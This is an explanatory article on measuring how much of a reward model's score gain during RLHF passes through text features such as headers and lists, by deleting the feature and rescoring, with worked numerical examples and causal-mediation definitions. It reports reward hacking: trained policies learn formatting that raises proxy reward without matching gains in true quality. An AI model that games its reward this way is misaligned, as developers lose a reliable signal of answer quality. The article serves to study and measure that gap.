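# How much of a reward-model gain comes from a given text feature: mediation analysis by removing the feature

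## What does it mean to say that a reward gain flows through a text feature?

Developers train chat assistants partly by scoring their answers with a second model, called a reward model, and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Scores rise during training, and the amount of formatting often rises too. Mediation analysis by feature removal is a method for finding out how much of the rise in scores comes from the added formatting. A researcher deletes the headers (or the bold type, or the closing summaries) from the answers, runs the reward model again, and measures how far the scores fall.

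### Reward models and training against them

The grader is a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a score, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Nobody specifies what number a given response deserves. The training data consist of pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person (or another model) preferred. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that response A beats response B:

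P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The formula uses only the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. Researchers therefore work with differences in score. When they compare several reward models, they also need a common unit, such as the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of reference responses.

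In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The starting policy is the model before the training under study, and the trained policy is the model after it. A penalty normally discourages the policy from drifting too far from the starting policy. The reward gain is the trained policy's mean score minus the starting policy's mean score on the same prompts.

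Best-of-n selection raises scores without changing the policy and takes less compute than reinforcement learning. A researcher draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This method can only select responses the policy could already write, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write things it seldom wrote before. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran both methods, with n up to 256, to distinguish a reward model's built-in biases from what a policy learns to exploit.

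### Why a higher score need not mean a better answer

Developers want good answers, but the score they can compute only approximates answer quality. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the score that training optimizes is usually called the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores and good answers tend to go together. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards text that was rare in the reward model's training data. On such text, surface traits that merely accompanied good answers in the training data can dominate the score. Extra formatting is also easier to produce than better reasoning, so training is likely to find it first. *Forecasting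 How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that headers, lists and greater length score highly, and that policies learn to produce them even where true quality does not improve.

To detect such a gap, researchers use a second measure called a gold reward, a score from stronger evaluators that they take as the best available measure of true quality. In the *Rent-Seeking* experiments, the policies and proxy reward models were small (one to two billion parameters), and the gold reward was the average of two reward models with eight billion parameters each. The proxies were trained on preference pairs that came from the gold reward, and the two used for reinforcement learning picked the right response on about 80% of pairs they had not seen. Even so, in one run the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level while the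 proxy reward kept climbing. By the end of training, across four pairings of policy and proxy, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward is also only a model, and two independent judge models agreed with it on 85% to 86% of a set of test pairs.

A figure like 41% means that some of a gain lacks support, but it doesn't identify which properties of the text produced the gain. Formatting is only one possibility, and a gain that comes from formatting may still be deserved, since headers can help a reader find things. The removal test addresses how much of a gain passes through headers, not whether that part should count.

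### Two paths from training to the score

We can divide any response into the level of some feature, m, and the rest of the text, c, and write its reward as r(c, m). If subscript 0 marks the starting policy and subscript 1 the trained policy, the reward gain is the average of r(c₁, m₁) over the prompts minus the average of r(c₀, m₀).

Training acts on the policy, and the policy then writes differently in both respects. This gives two routes by which training can move the score:

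- training → feature → score
- training → remainder → score

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Here the cause is training, the effect is the gain in reward-model score, and the mediator is a text feature such as headers. The part of the gain that flows through headers is the part that arises because training changed the policy's use of headers and headers affect the score. Both links are necessary. If the reward model adds a full point for headers but the policy used them just as often before training, none of the gain flows through headers. The same is true if training triples the policy's use of headers but the reward model's scores do not depend on them.

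Three publicly available models, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, provide evidence for the first link. Wang and colleagues ran their formatting detector on successive versions of each model. The share of responses with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, during preference training. It then stayed flat through the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

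Textbook diagrams label the second route "direct", which is a little misleading here. A reward model sees only the prompt and the response, so training can affect the score only through the text. "Direct" therefore means "through the rest of the text", which includes the facts and reasoning but also the tone, the disclaimers and any flattery. A small mediated share for headers doesn't show that the rest of the gain is substance. It is just as easy to assume in advance that the feature has no worth of its own. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) does this when it draws much the same path from response to surface features to estimated reward and labels the features a "spurious mediator".

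An invented example shows how deletion pulls the two routes apart. Someone asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. Here is a plain answer:

> Fill it halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. Boil it, then leave it for an hour. Rinse it twice, or the next cup will taste of vinegar.

And here is the same answer with headers and bold:

You can descale a kettle by filling it halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar, boiling it, and leaving it for an hour. You then need to rinse it twice, or the next cup will taste of vinegar.

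Suppose the trained policy wrote the formatted version, and the starting policy answered the same question with only "Boil some vinegar in it and rinse." A researcher deletes the two header lines and the bold marks from the trained policy's answer, which leaves the plain version, and then scores all three texts.

| Text | Notation | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's answer | r(c₀, m₀) | 1.0 |
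| Trained policy's answer | r(c₁, m₁) | 3.0 |
| Trained policy's answer, formatting deleted | r(c₁, m₀) | 2.2 |

The gain is 2.0 points. Deleting the formatting lowers the score by 0.8, so by this measure 40% of the gain runs through the formatting. The remaining 1.2 points, or 60%, run through the fuller instructions. The formatting's share would have been zero if the stripped answer had scored 3.0, and 100% if it had scored 1.0. One prompt is too little evidence, so a real test averages over hundreds. It also has to account for a starting policy that already uses some headers. There are several ways to do that, each with its own formal definition (the controlled and natural effects), and they sometimes give different answers.

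### Why comparing formatted with unformatted responses is not enough

A quicker method, which requires no editing, would be to collect a few thousand scored responses and take the difference in mean score between those with headers and those without.

But the two piles differ in more than headers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of measuring how a reward model responds to sentiment on data where the very negative responses also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in mean scores then includes any effects of the typos and formatting, so it can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the score.

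Comparing the mean rewards of responses with and without headers almost certainly mixes the effect of headers with the effects of other features. A policy is likely to use headers when a question calls for a long, many-sided answer and to skip them when someone asks for a date, so responses with headers also tend to be longer and more thorough. The difference in means then includes the effect of that thoroughness. It can also understate the effect of headers, if the policy formats most heavily on the questions it answers least well. A larger sample only estimates the same mixed quantity more precisely. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the differences between questions, but the response with headers may still be longer. Statistical adjustment corrects only for differences that somebody measured, such as length or typos.

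Removal avoids all this by comparing each response with an edited copy of itself. The two versions then have the same length, topic, accuracy and tone, provided that the edit doesn't change them. This is fairly easy to arrange for formatting. Wang and colleagues wrote eight fixed editing rules, each of which deletes one behaviour and keeps the rest of the text word for word. Sentiment is harder because no fixed rule can turn a hostile film review into a friendly one. A language model can, but it tends to correct typos too, a bias that Reber and colleagues try to cancel by rewriting each text twice. A removal test therefore depends on the quality of the edit rather than on how well two groups of responses match.

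### Where mediation analysis comes from

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, traces the idea of splitting an effect by route to Sewall Wright's path analysis of the 1920s and 1930s and, in the social sciences, to a regression method that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. Those methods assumed linear relations. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed for epidemiology that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased estimates. Randomizing the exposure alone is not enough either, even in a crossover trial, where each patient gets both treatments in turn. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, gave definitions that work without linearity. One of his examples is a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin,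 which itself affects the disease. The aspirin plays the same role as the headers in the kettle example. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language-model research by applying it to the inside of a network. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how much of the shift from "she" to "he" passed through particular neurons and attention heads of GPT-2. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit that work with popularizing causal methods in the study of model internals. The removal test uses the same logic, but its mediator is in the text that passes from one model to another, so anyone can read it.

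Vig and colleagues also pointed out that researchers can run a model on the same input under as many conditions as they like, whereas nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug. A reward model can score the kettle answer with and without its headers, so researchers can observe both scores. But they cannot observe the answer that the trained policy would have written if training had never changed its formatting. The edited text stands in for that answer, and it may be a poor substitute, because a writer who cannot use headers might have put the steps in a different order or led with the warning about the taste.

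## Which quantity does removing a feature measure?

The kettle example was easier than most real cases because the starting policy's answer had no formatting, so deleting all the formatting from the trained policy's answer also returned it to the starting level of formatting. But starting policies usually use some headers, lists and bold type. Deleting every header from a trained policy's answers is therefore a bigger edit than removing only the increase in headers, and the two edits give different scores. A researcher also has to decide whether to edit the starting policy's answers. Depending on these choices, the same two policies and the same reward model can yield 53% or 24% for "the part of the gain that comes from headers".

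### Four definitions

Nobody disputes the gain itself:

gain = E[r(c₁, m₁)] − E[r(c₀, m₀)]

E stands for the average over prompts, and over the different responses that a policy may write to one prompt. The formulas below omit it to save space. A zero in the second position, as in r(c₁, 0), means the score after an editor has deleted every instance of the feature. A researcher could call any of these four quantities the feature's part of the gain:

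- (a) Delete the feature from the trained policy's responses: r(c₁, m₁) − r(c₁, 0).
- (b) Delete the feature from both policies' responses and see how much the gain shrinks: [r(c₁, m₁) − r(c₀, m₀)] − [r(c₁, 0) − r(c₀, 0)].
- (c) Reset the feature in the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's level: r(c₁, m₁) − r(c₁, m₀).
- (d) Take the starting policy's responses and raise the feature to the trained policy's level: r(c₀, m₁) − r(c₀, m₀).

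All four assume that an editor can change m and leave c alone.

Quantity (a) is the feature's price in the trained policy's outputs. In their forecasting paper, Wang and colleagues define a feature's price as the mean drop in score when they delete the feature and keep every other character. They can measure it on any set of responses, so a feature's price can differ between the starting policy's outputs and the trained policy's.

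The second bracket in (b), r(c₁, 0) − r(c₀, 0), is a controlled direct effect, the gain that remains when a researcher fixes the feature at one level, here zero, in both policies' outputs. Subtracting it from the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the portion eliminated. Robins and Greenland worked with the medical counterpart, which is the fraction of exposure-caused disease that doctors could prevent by controlling the intermediate variable. When the exposure and the intermediate interact, a trial that randomizes the exposure and an intervention on the intermediate can still estimate that fraction, but it cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

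Quantities (c) and (d) both move the feature from m₀ to m₁, as training did, but in different surrounding text. The total indirect effect, (c), uses the trained policy's text, and the pure indirect effect, (d), uses the starting policy's. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the total indirect effect and its complement, the pure direct effect r(c₁, m₀) − r(c₀, m₀). Pearl adopted their definition of the direct effect but called it "natural" instead of "pure". Pearl's indirect effect is (d), but other writers also use "natural indirect effect" for (c), so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which one a paper computed.

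### A worked example

Let m be the number of headers in a response, and let c be the number of points that a reward model gives to the rest of the text. Suppose that the reward is

r(c, m) = c + 0.1m + 0.05cm

Each header earns 0.1 points, plus a bonus of 0.05 for every point of content. This invented reward model pays more for a header on a substantial answer than on an empty one. The starting policy writes answers with c = 0 and two headers, and the trained policy writes answers with c = 1 and six headers. Six texts matter, two of them real and four edited:

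| Text | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's answer | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Trained policy's answer | 1 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Trained answer, all headers deleted | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Starting answer, all headers deleted | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Trained answer, cut back to two headers | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Starting answer, raised to six headers | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

The gain is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7 points. The four definitions divide it as follows:

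| Definition | Calculation | Points | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Feature price in trained outputs | 1.9 − 1.0 | 0.9 | 53% |
| (b) Portion eliminated | 1.7 − (1.0 − 0.0) | 0.7 | 41% |
| (c) Total indirect effect | 1.9 − 1.3 | 0.6 | 35% |
| (d) Pure indirect effect | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 | 24% |

To see where the differences come from, it helps to break the 1.7 points into pieces:

- 1.0 for better content, which the trained policy would earn with no headers at all
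- 0.4 for four extra headers at their basic price
- 0.2 for the bonus that those four headers earn by sitting on better content
- 0.1 for the bonus that the two old headers now earn, again because the content is better

The pure indirect effect contains only the 0.4. The total indirect effect also includes the 0.2, which VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, calls a mediated interaction. The portion eliminated includes the last 0.1 as well. The feature price reaches 0.9 because it also includes 0.2 points that the starting policy was already earning with its two headers. Those points aren't in the list because they aren't part of the gain.

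Standard mediation software gives the total indirect effect for a model of this kind. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) writes the outcome as θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂m + θ₃am and the mediator m as β₀ + β₁a, where a is 1 with the exposure and 0 without it. When a changes from 0 to 1, the indirect effect is β₁θ₂ + β₁θ₃ and the direct effect is θ₁ + θ₃β₀. In the header example, training is the exposure, with θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0.1, θ₃ = 0.05, β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 4. The indirect effect is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the direct effect is 1.1, which add up to the full 1.7.

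Without the bonus, r = c + 0.1m. The starting policy still scores 0.2 and the trained policy scores 1.6, so the gain is 1.4. Definitions (b), (c) and (d) all give 0.4 points, or 29% of the gain. The feature price is 0.6, or 43%, because it includes the two headers that the starting policy already had.

For (b), (c) and (d) to agree, the reward must be additive, that is, one function of c plus another function of m. If the first header adds half a point and the tenth adds almost nothing, the three definitions still agree, as long as the headers' total value doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Texts on mediation often say that the definitions coincide in linear models, meaning linear models without a product term.

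### Real reward models are not additive

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, although they collected it for another purpose. They retrained a reward model eight times, using an equal dose each time to raise or lower the reward it gives for list markers, and then measured how much that reward had actually changed. On samples from the supervised policy, before any reinforcement learning, the average absolute change was 0.88 standard deviations. On responses from policies trained with 600 steps of reinforcement learning, it was only 0.32. For headers and bold type, the corresponding figures are 0.73 and 0.64.

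These reward changes come from deleting the whole feature, so in principle they could differ because the number of markers differs. But the trained policies' responses averaged 15.5 list markers, so if each marker changed the reward by a fixed amount, the earlier responses would have needed roughly 40 each. That is implausible, because responses in this testbed averaged only about 220 tokens before training. A list marker's effect on the reward must therefore depend on how many there already are, on the surrounding text, or on both. Only dependence on the surrounding text would make (b), (c) and (d) disagree, and these figures don't separate it from dependence on the number of markers.

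Interaction can also have the opposite sign. If the invented reward model gave headers a penalty of 0.05 per point of content instead of a bonus, the trained policy would score 1.3 and the gain would be 1.1. The feature price would be 0.3 (27%), the portion eliminated 0.1 (9%), the total indirect effect 0.2 (18%) and the pure indirect effect 0.4 (36%). The pure indirect effect, which gave the smallest share before, now gives the largest. A reader who sees only one of these figures therefore cannot treat it as an upper or lower bound on the others.

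### Which figure to use

A developer who wants to know how much headers add to the scores of today's outputs needs the feature price. In the main example, deleting the headers from the trained policy's answers would lower the average score by 0.9 points. This drop depends on the trained policy and the reward model, so it would be the same even if the headers had been there before training.

Suppose training had improved the content but left the number of headers at two. The gain would be 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 points. Because training didn't change the number of headers, none of this gain came through headers in the sense of the previous section, and the total and pure indirect effects are both zero. But the feature price is 0.3 points, or 27% of the gain, and even the portion eliminated is 0.1 points, or 9%.

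The portion eliminated is the right figure for someone considering a ban on headers. If neither policy could use them, the gain from training would fall by 0.7 points, from 1.7 to 1.0. A team that has run the removal test on both policies can calculate this figure by subtracting the drop in reward for the starting outputs (0.2) from the drop for the trained outputs (0.9).

Epidemiologists disagree about whether this difference means anything when there is interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that it then loses its meaningful causal interpretation. That seems too strong for a ban, which would remove exactly 0.7 of the gain. The warning does apply if someone reads 0.7 as the contribution of the *increase* in headers, because 0.1 of it comes from headers that were already there.

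The contribution of the increase in headers can be measured as either the total or the pure indirect effect. The total indirect effect is the reward the trained policy would lose if someone undid the increase, and the pure indirect effect is the reward the starting policy would have gained from the increase alone. The 0.2-point difference between them required both better content and more headers, and no further measurement can show which of the two to credit for it.

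An extreme example from Pearl shows how far the total and pure indirect effects can differ. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. We also assume that aspirin does nothing by itself. If the patient takes the drug without aspirin, he doesn't recover, so the total indirect effect through aspirin is 100% of the benefit. If he takes aspirin without the drug, he doesn't recover either, so the pure indirect effect is 0%.

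There are two good reasons to prefer the total indirect effect in a removal test. First, it uses scores for text close to what the trained policy writes, whereas the pure indirect effect requires a score for something like an answer with six headers and no content. Second, it and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect, 0.6 + 1.1 = 1.7. Pearl's natural direct and natural indirect effects, 1.1 and 0.4, add up to only 1.5. He shows that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from the trained policy back to the starting one. That reverse effect is −0.6, so the total is 1.1 − (−0.6) = 1.7.

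### Controlled and natural effects

So far, all answers from a given policy have had the same number of headers, so holding headers at two gives the same number as holding them at the starting policy's level. The distinction matters once the header count varies from prompt to prompt.

This example applies the original reward formula, including the bonus, to two prompts, a request for instructions and a simple factual question. The starting policy has c = 0 on both prompts and uses four headers on the first and none on the second. The trained policy uses six headers on both. Its content improves to c = 2 on the first prompt and stays at 0 on the second. The averages, including the gain of 1.7, are the same as in the earlier example.

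| Number of headers in the trained policy's answers | Instructions | Factual question | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, as written | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Two on every prompt | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| As many as the starting policy used on that prompt | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Holding both policies at two headers on every prompt leaves a gain of 1.1, so the portion eliminated at that level is 0.6. Giving each trained answer the number of headers that the starting policy used on the same prompt lowers the mean score by 0.5, which is the total indirect effect. The two quantities differ because the starting policy put its headers on the prompt where they add most to the score, while the uniform level gives every prompt two.

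Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. The controlled effect sets the mediator to one level for everybody, while the natural effect leaves it at the level each case would have had without treatment. In his example, a drug causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the manufacturer might want to remove this side effect. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches but patients still took aspirin for headaches with other causes. The equivalent for a language model would be to correct training so that it no longer increases the number of headers and the policy keeps using them as it did before. The natural direct effect estimates the gain that would remain if the correction changed nothing else.

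*A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* rejects natural effects as a guide to policy. In its example of hormone therapy, breast cancer and screening, a health service can try to persuade every woman to have a mammogram, but it cannot assign each woman the screening she would have chosen if she hadn't taken hormones. The paper also warns that a natural indirect effect of 50% does not mean that blocking the intermediate would prevent 50% of the harm. The two quantities also differ in the header example, where the total indirect effect is 35% of the gain but a ban would remove 41%.

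The practical half of the objection is weaker for language models. A researcher can run the starting policy on the same prompt and count its headers, which has no equivalent in the hormone case. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that, in general, an experiment could in principle test a controlled effect but not a natural one. For text, the remaining doubt is whether an edited answer can stand in for one that was never written.

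### The choice of reference level

A controlled effect requires somebody to choose a level, and zero is only one option. In the main example the controlled direct effect at m headers is 1 + 0.05m, so the portion eliminated depends on the level:

| Headers allowed in both policies' outputs | Gain that remains | Portion eliminated | Share of the 1.7-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 41% |
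| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 35% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 24% |
| 14 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

The rows for two and six headers reproduce the total and pure indirect effects. When each policy uses one constant level, fixing the feature at the starting level always gives (c), and fixing it at the trained level always gives (d). If the reward model were additive, all the rows would be the same.

Zero is the obvious reference level for a team that plans to strip all formatting, but two headers is a better one for a team whose style guide would allow two per answer. Some features have no usable zero. A response of length zero has no content to score, so length needs another reference level or method.

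Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity tracked any of five stylistic properties: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They held those neurons at fixed values while the model scored two responses, and treated the remaining difference in score as a controlled direct effect. They tried three reference values: zero, each neuron's median on a validation set, and its value on the other response. They identify the third option with a natural direct effect. The median gave the best accuracy on reward-model benchmarks.

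Accuracy was a sensible criterion for them because they wanted a better reward model. Accuracy wouldn't justify the same choice in a study of where a gain came from, because the reference level there should match a situation somebody cares about. Also, an activation of zero in a neuron doesn't necessarily correspond to plain text, whereas zero headers means the text has no headers.

### Why published tests delete the whole feature

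Deletion is much easier than the edits that the two indirect effects require. A program can remove every bold mark from a thousand responses by a fixed rule. To cut an answer from six headers to two, an editor has to decide which two to keep, and headers over different paragraphs may not add the same reward. On some prompts the trained policy will have used fewer headers than the starting policy, so the editor has to write new ones. The pure indirect effect requires writing new headers for almost every response, including "Boil some vinegar in it and rinse" in the kettle example.

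The level to aim for is also uncertain. A policy writes a different answer each time it runs, so the number of headers the starting policy would have used is a distribution, and a researcher has to draw one starting response per prompt or average over several. Deleting the feature entirely avoids this problem. The feature price doesn't require access to the starting policy, so a researcher can measure it for a model whose earlier versions were never released. Developers also need it to check what a reward model currently rewards.

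Deletion is further justified when the starting policy never uses the feature, because m₀ is then 0 and (a), (b) and (c) are identical. This is why the kettle example has a single share of 40%. Only the pure indirect effect can still differ, since it places the feature in the starting policy's text. The choice between the first three definitions may hardly matter for a rare habit that training created, such as adding a list of external resources, but it can matter a lot for headers and bold type.

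In their rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues apply a version of (a) to rent, the proxy reward minus the gold reward, instead of to the proxy reward alone. For each behaviour, they delete it from the final outputs and divide the mean fall in rent by the excess rent, which is the rise in mean rent since the start of training. This ratio measures how much rent a fixed deletion would remove, relative to the increase. It is not the fraction of the increase that arose because the policy changed its use of the behaviour, since the numerator includes any rent that the behaviour already carried before training. To calculate the portion eliminated, one would also need to apply the same rewrites to the starting policy's outputs and subtract the rent that they remove there.

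### Turning points into a mediated share

The mediated share is the feature's part of the gain divided by the whole gain, and it means little unless the author says which definition of the part was used. Dividing the mean part by the mean gain is better than averaging per-prompt shares. When the two policies score almost the same on a prompt, the share for that prompt can be very large or have the wrong sign, and a few such prompts can dominate the average.

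The same thing can happen to the overall share if the total gain is small. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a related ratio, the share of a proxy gain that has no matching gain in gold reward. They calculate that ratio only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25 standard deviations.

A mediated share can also exceed 100%. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which a reward model compares two explanations of why leaves change colour. The longer one has bold type and several paragraphs, but it invents an "autumn hormone". The plain one is correct. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0.0156 points higher. With the style-related neurons held at their medians, it scores the correct answer 0.0625 points higher. That is a change of 0.0781, five times the original gap, so the share "due to style" is about 500%. The share is this large because style favoured the wrong answer and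 the rest of the text favoured the correct one, so the two effects mostly cancelled in the original gap.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, had the same difficulty ranking the steps of an AI agent's work by the share of their effect on the final decision that passed through later steps. When a step's direct and mediated effects oppose each other, its mediated share goes above one, and it ranks above a step whose entire effect passes through later steps. Text features could be misranked in the same way if researchers compared shares from different training runs, because a modest effect of headers becomes a large share in a run where the content got worse and the total gain was small. Comparing effects in points, on a common scale, avoids this problem.

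## What must be true for the result to be causal?

Every definition in the previous section uses at least one score for a text that neither policy wrote, such as r(c₁, 0) or r(c₁, m₀). In medicine, researchers have to estimate the corresponding outcome from other patients, and the estimate is causal only under strong conditions. A reward model can score the missing text directly once someone writes it, so most of the standard conditions are easy to meet, but the result then depends on how the text was edited.

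### The conditions in ordinary mediation studies

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, use the example of an experiment in which 136 students watched a local news programme that ended with a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version rated public order as more important (5.43 against 4.75 on average) and were somewhat less tolerant of the Klan (2.59 against 3.13). These differences don't establish that the story lowered tolerance by raising concern for order, because the experimenters randomized only the story. Conservative students may have worried more about order and also, in some cases, had more sympathy for the Klan. Political ideology would then affect both the mediator (concern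 for order) and the outcome (tolerance).

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists four kinds of common cause that researchers must rule out or adjust for:

- causes shared by the treatment and the outcome
- causes shared by the treatment and the mediator
- causes shared by the mediator and the outcome, such as political ideology in the Klan experiment
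- causes shared by the mediator and the outcome that the treatment itself changes

Randomizing the treatment rules out causes shared by the treatment and any later variable, but the mediator and the outcome can still share causes. Estimating a controlled direct effect requires weaker assumptions than estimating the natural effects. It requires only that neither the treatment nor the mediator shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome.

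Common causes of the mediator and the outcome are hardest to handle when the treatment changes them. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, randomized high-school students in Taipei between a fixed sequence of Python exercises and one that an algorithm adapted to each student. Among the 770 students they analysed, the adaptive sequence raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, and a mediation analysis suggests that greater engagement was responsible. But they didn't randomize engagement, so better-chosen exercises could have improved students' understanding early on, which could then have raised both their engagement and their exam scores. An analysis that ignored early understanding would attribute its effect on scores to engagement, while adjusting for it in the usual way would remove part of the exercises'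 effect. Imai and colleagues point out that even if such a variable is measured perfectly, recovering the natural effects requires a further assumption, for instance that the direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator.

Natural effects also require cross-world independence. In Pearl's aspirin example, a patient's response to the drug at a fixed dose of aspirin must be unrelated to how much aspirin he would have taken without the drug, at least among patients with the same background characteristics. We can't observe both in the same patient, because he either takes the drug or doesn't. Imai and colleagues use a slightly different version of the condition and stress that even a randomized experiment cannot test it directly. They propose a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly the unexplained variation in the mediator and in the outcome would have to be correlated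 to reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

### What editing makes unnecessary

In a removal test, the treatment is replacing the starting policy with the trained one. Both policies answer the same prompts, so no property of a prompt can influence which policy answers it. If the researcher also generates both sets of answers in the same way, the treatment shares no cause with the headers or the score. Even a small difference in sampling can distort the results. Wang and colleagues report in their forecasting paper that they first sampled responses without the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Their estimates of how much each feature affects the score were 2.6 to 3.8 times too high, and they discarded them.

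To establish what caused the difference between two policies, the policies must also differ only in the training under study. Two released models may differ in their data, reward model and length of training, and a removal test on their outputs can't show which of these led to the extra headers. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all runs from one parent policy the same starting weights, random seed and order of prompts. The control run trains against a placebo, a reward model retrained on the same texts as the others but with labels that don't change how much it rewards each feature.

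Headers and scores still have common causes, but these can't explain a change in score when an editor changes only the headers, because the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response. This is true even of common causes that training changes, such as length. In one set-up in Wang and colleagues' rent-seeking paper, the mean response grew from 224 to 420 tokens, and the added length probably both leads to more headers and affects the score directly. An editor can delete the headers from a 420-token answer and leave its length nearly unchanged, without having to measure or model the effect of length.

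All this assumes that the edited text still contains c₁. If the edit turns c₁ into something else, c′, the measured fall in score is

r(c₁, m₁) − r(c′, 0) = [r(c₁, m₁) − r(c₁, 0)] + [r(c₁, 0) − r(c′, 0)]

The first bracket is the feature's effect on the reward, and the second is the error from off-target changes. Using more prompts doesn't reduce this error. Rewriting twice can cancel it if the off-target changes are the same in both directions of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of everything else.

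### A well-defined edit

*Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) criticizes studies that estimate the effect of obesity on mortality without specifying how people would lose weight. Dieting, exercise and serious illness all lower body mass index but affect survival differently, so "the effect of a lower body mass index" is not a single quantity. Such studies violate consistency, the condition that a given level of the treatment corresponds to a definite outcome. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) discusses consistency as one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect.

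"Less formatted" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the kettle answer is a list of three numbered steps. An editor can delete the numbers and keep three separate lines, run the lines together into a paragraph, or run them together and add "first" and "then" so that the paragraph reads naturally. None of these versions contains a list, and a reward model may give each a different score.

The rules in the forecasting paper involve a choice of this kind. One rule removes the markup for headers and bold type but keeps the words, and another removes list markers but keeps the lines. When Wang and colleagues delete all formatting at once, they also join the lines of each list into a paragraph. In 18,537 responses that contained both kinds of formatting, removing headers and bold type lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing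 all formatting lowered it by 0.485, which is 0.283 more than the sum of the separate effects. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to how the reward model scores the two features together. They may well be right, but joining the lines could account for some of it. Scoring a version that has no markup but keeps its line breaks would show how much.

When a language model does the editing, its instruction defines the feature being measured. Reber and colleagues note that telling the model to make a response more helpful produces different rewrites from telling it to make the response more helpful by adding relevant information, so the two instructions measure different attributes.

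The result of a removal test comes from one particular edit, so readers need to know what the edit was. This is true even if a cause doesn't need a well-defined intervention. *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* defends a framework in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate them, and interventions are only convenient ways to investigate them. Researchers can check how much the choice of edit matters by repeating the test with two or three reasonable edits. If the score falls by similar amounts, they can fairly call it the effect of the list. If not, they should report each fall with the edit that produced it.

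Imai and colleagues also assume that the outcome depends only on the mediator's level, not on how that level came about. A reward model satisfies this assumption because it gives the same text the same score whoever wrote it. To learn what the policy would have written without headers, a researcher needs a different method. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes one from Robins and colleagues that splits the treatment into components that act through different paths. This could mean training another policy against a reward model that gives no credit for headers. That requires a full training run, and the result would include whatever the policy learned to do instead.

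### Separating the feature from the content

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study how an attribute of a text affects an outcome, such as how the politeness of an email affects how quickly someone replies. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the attribute, a part that depends only on the writer's other aims, and a part that depends on both. They estimate the effect of changing the attribute-only part while holding the rest fixed.

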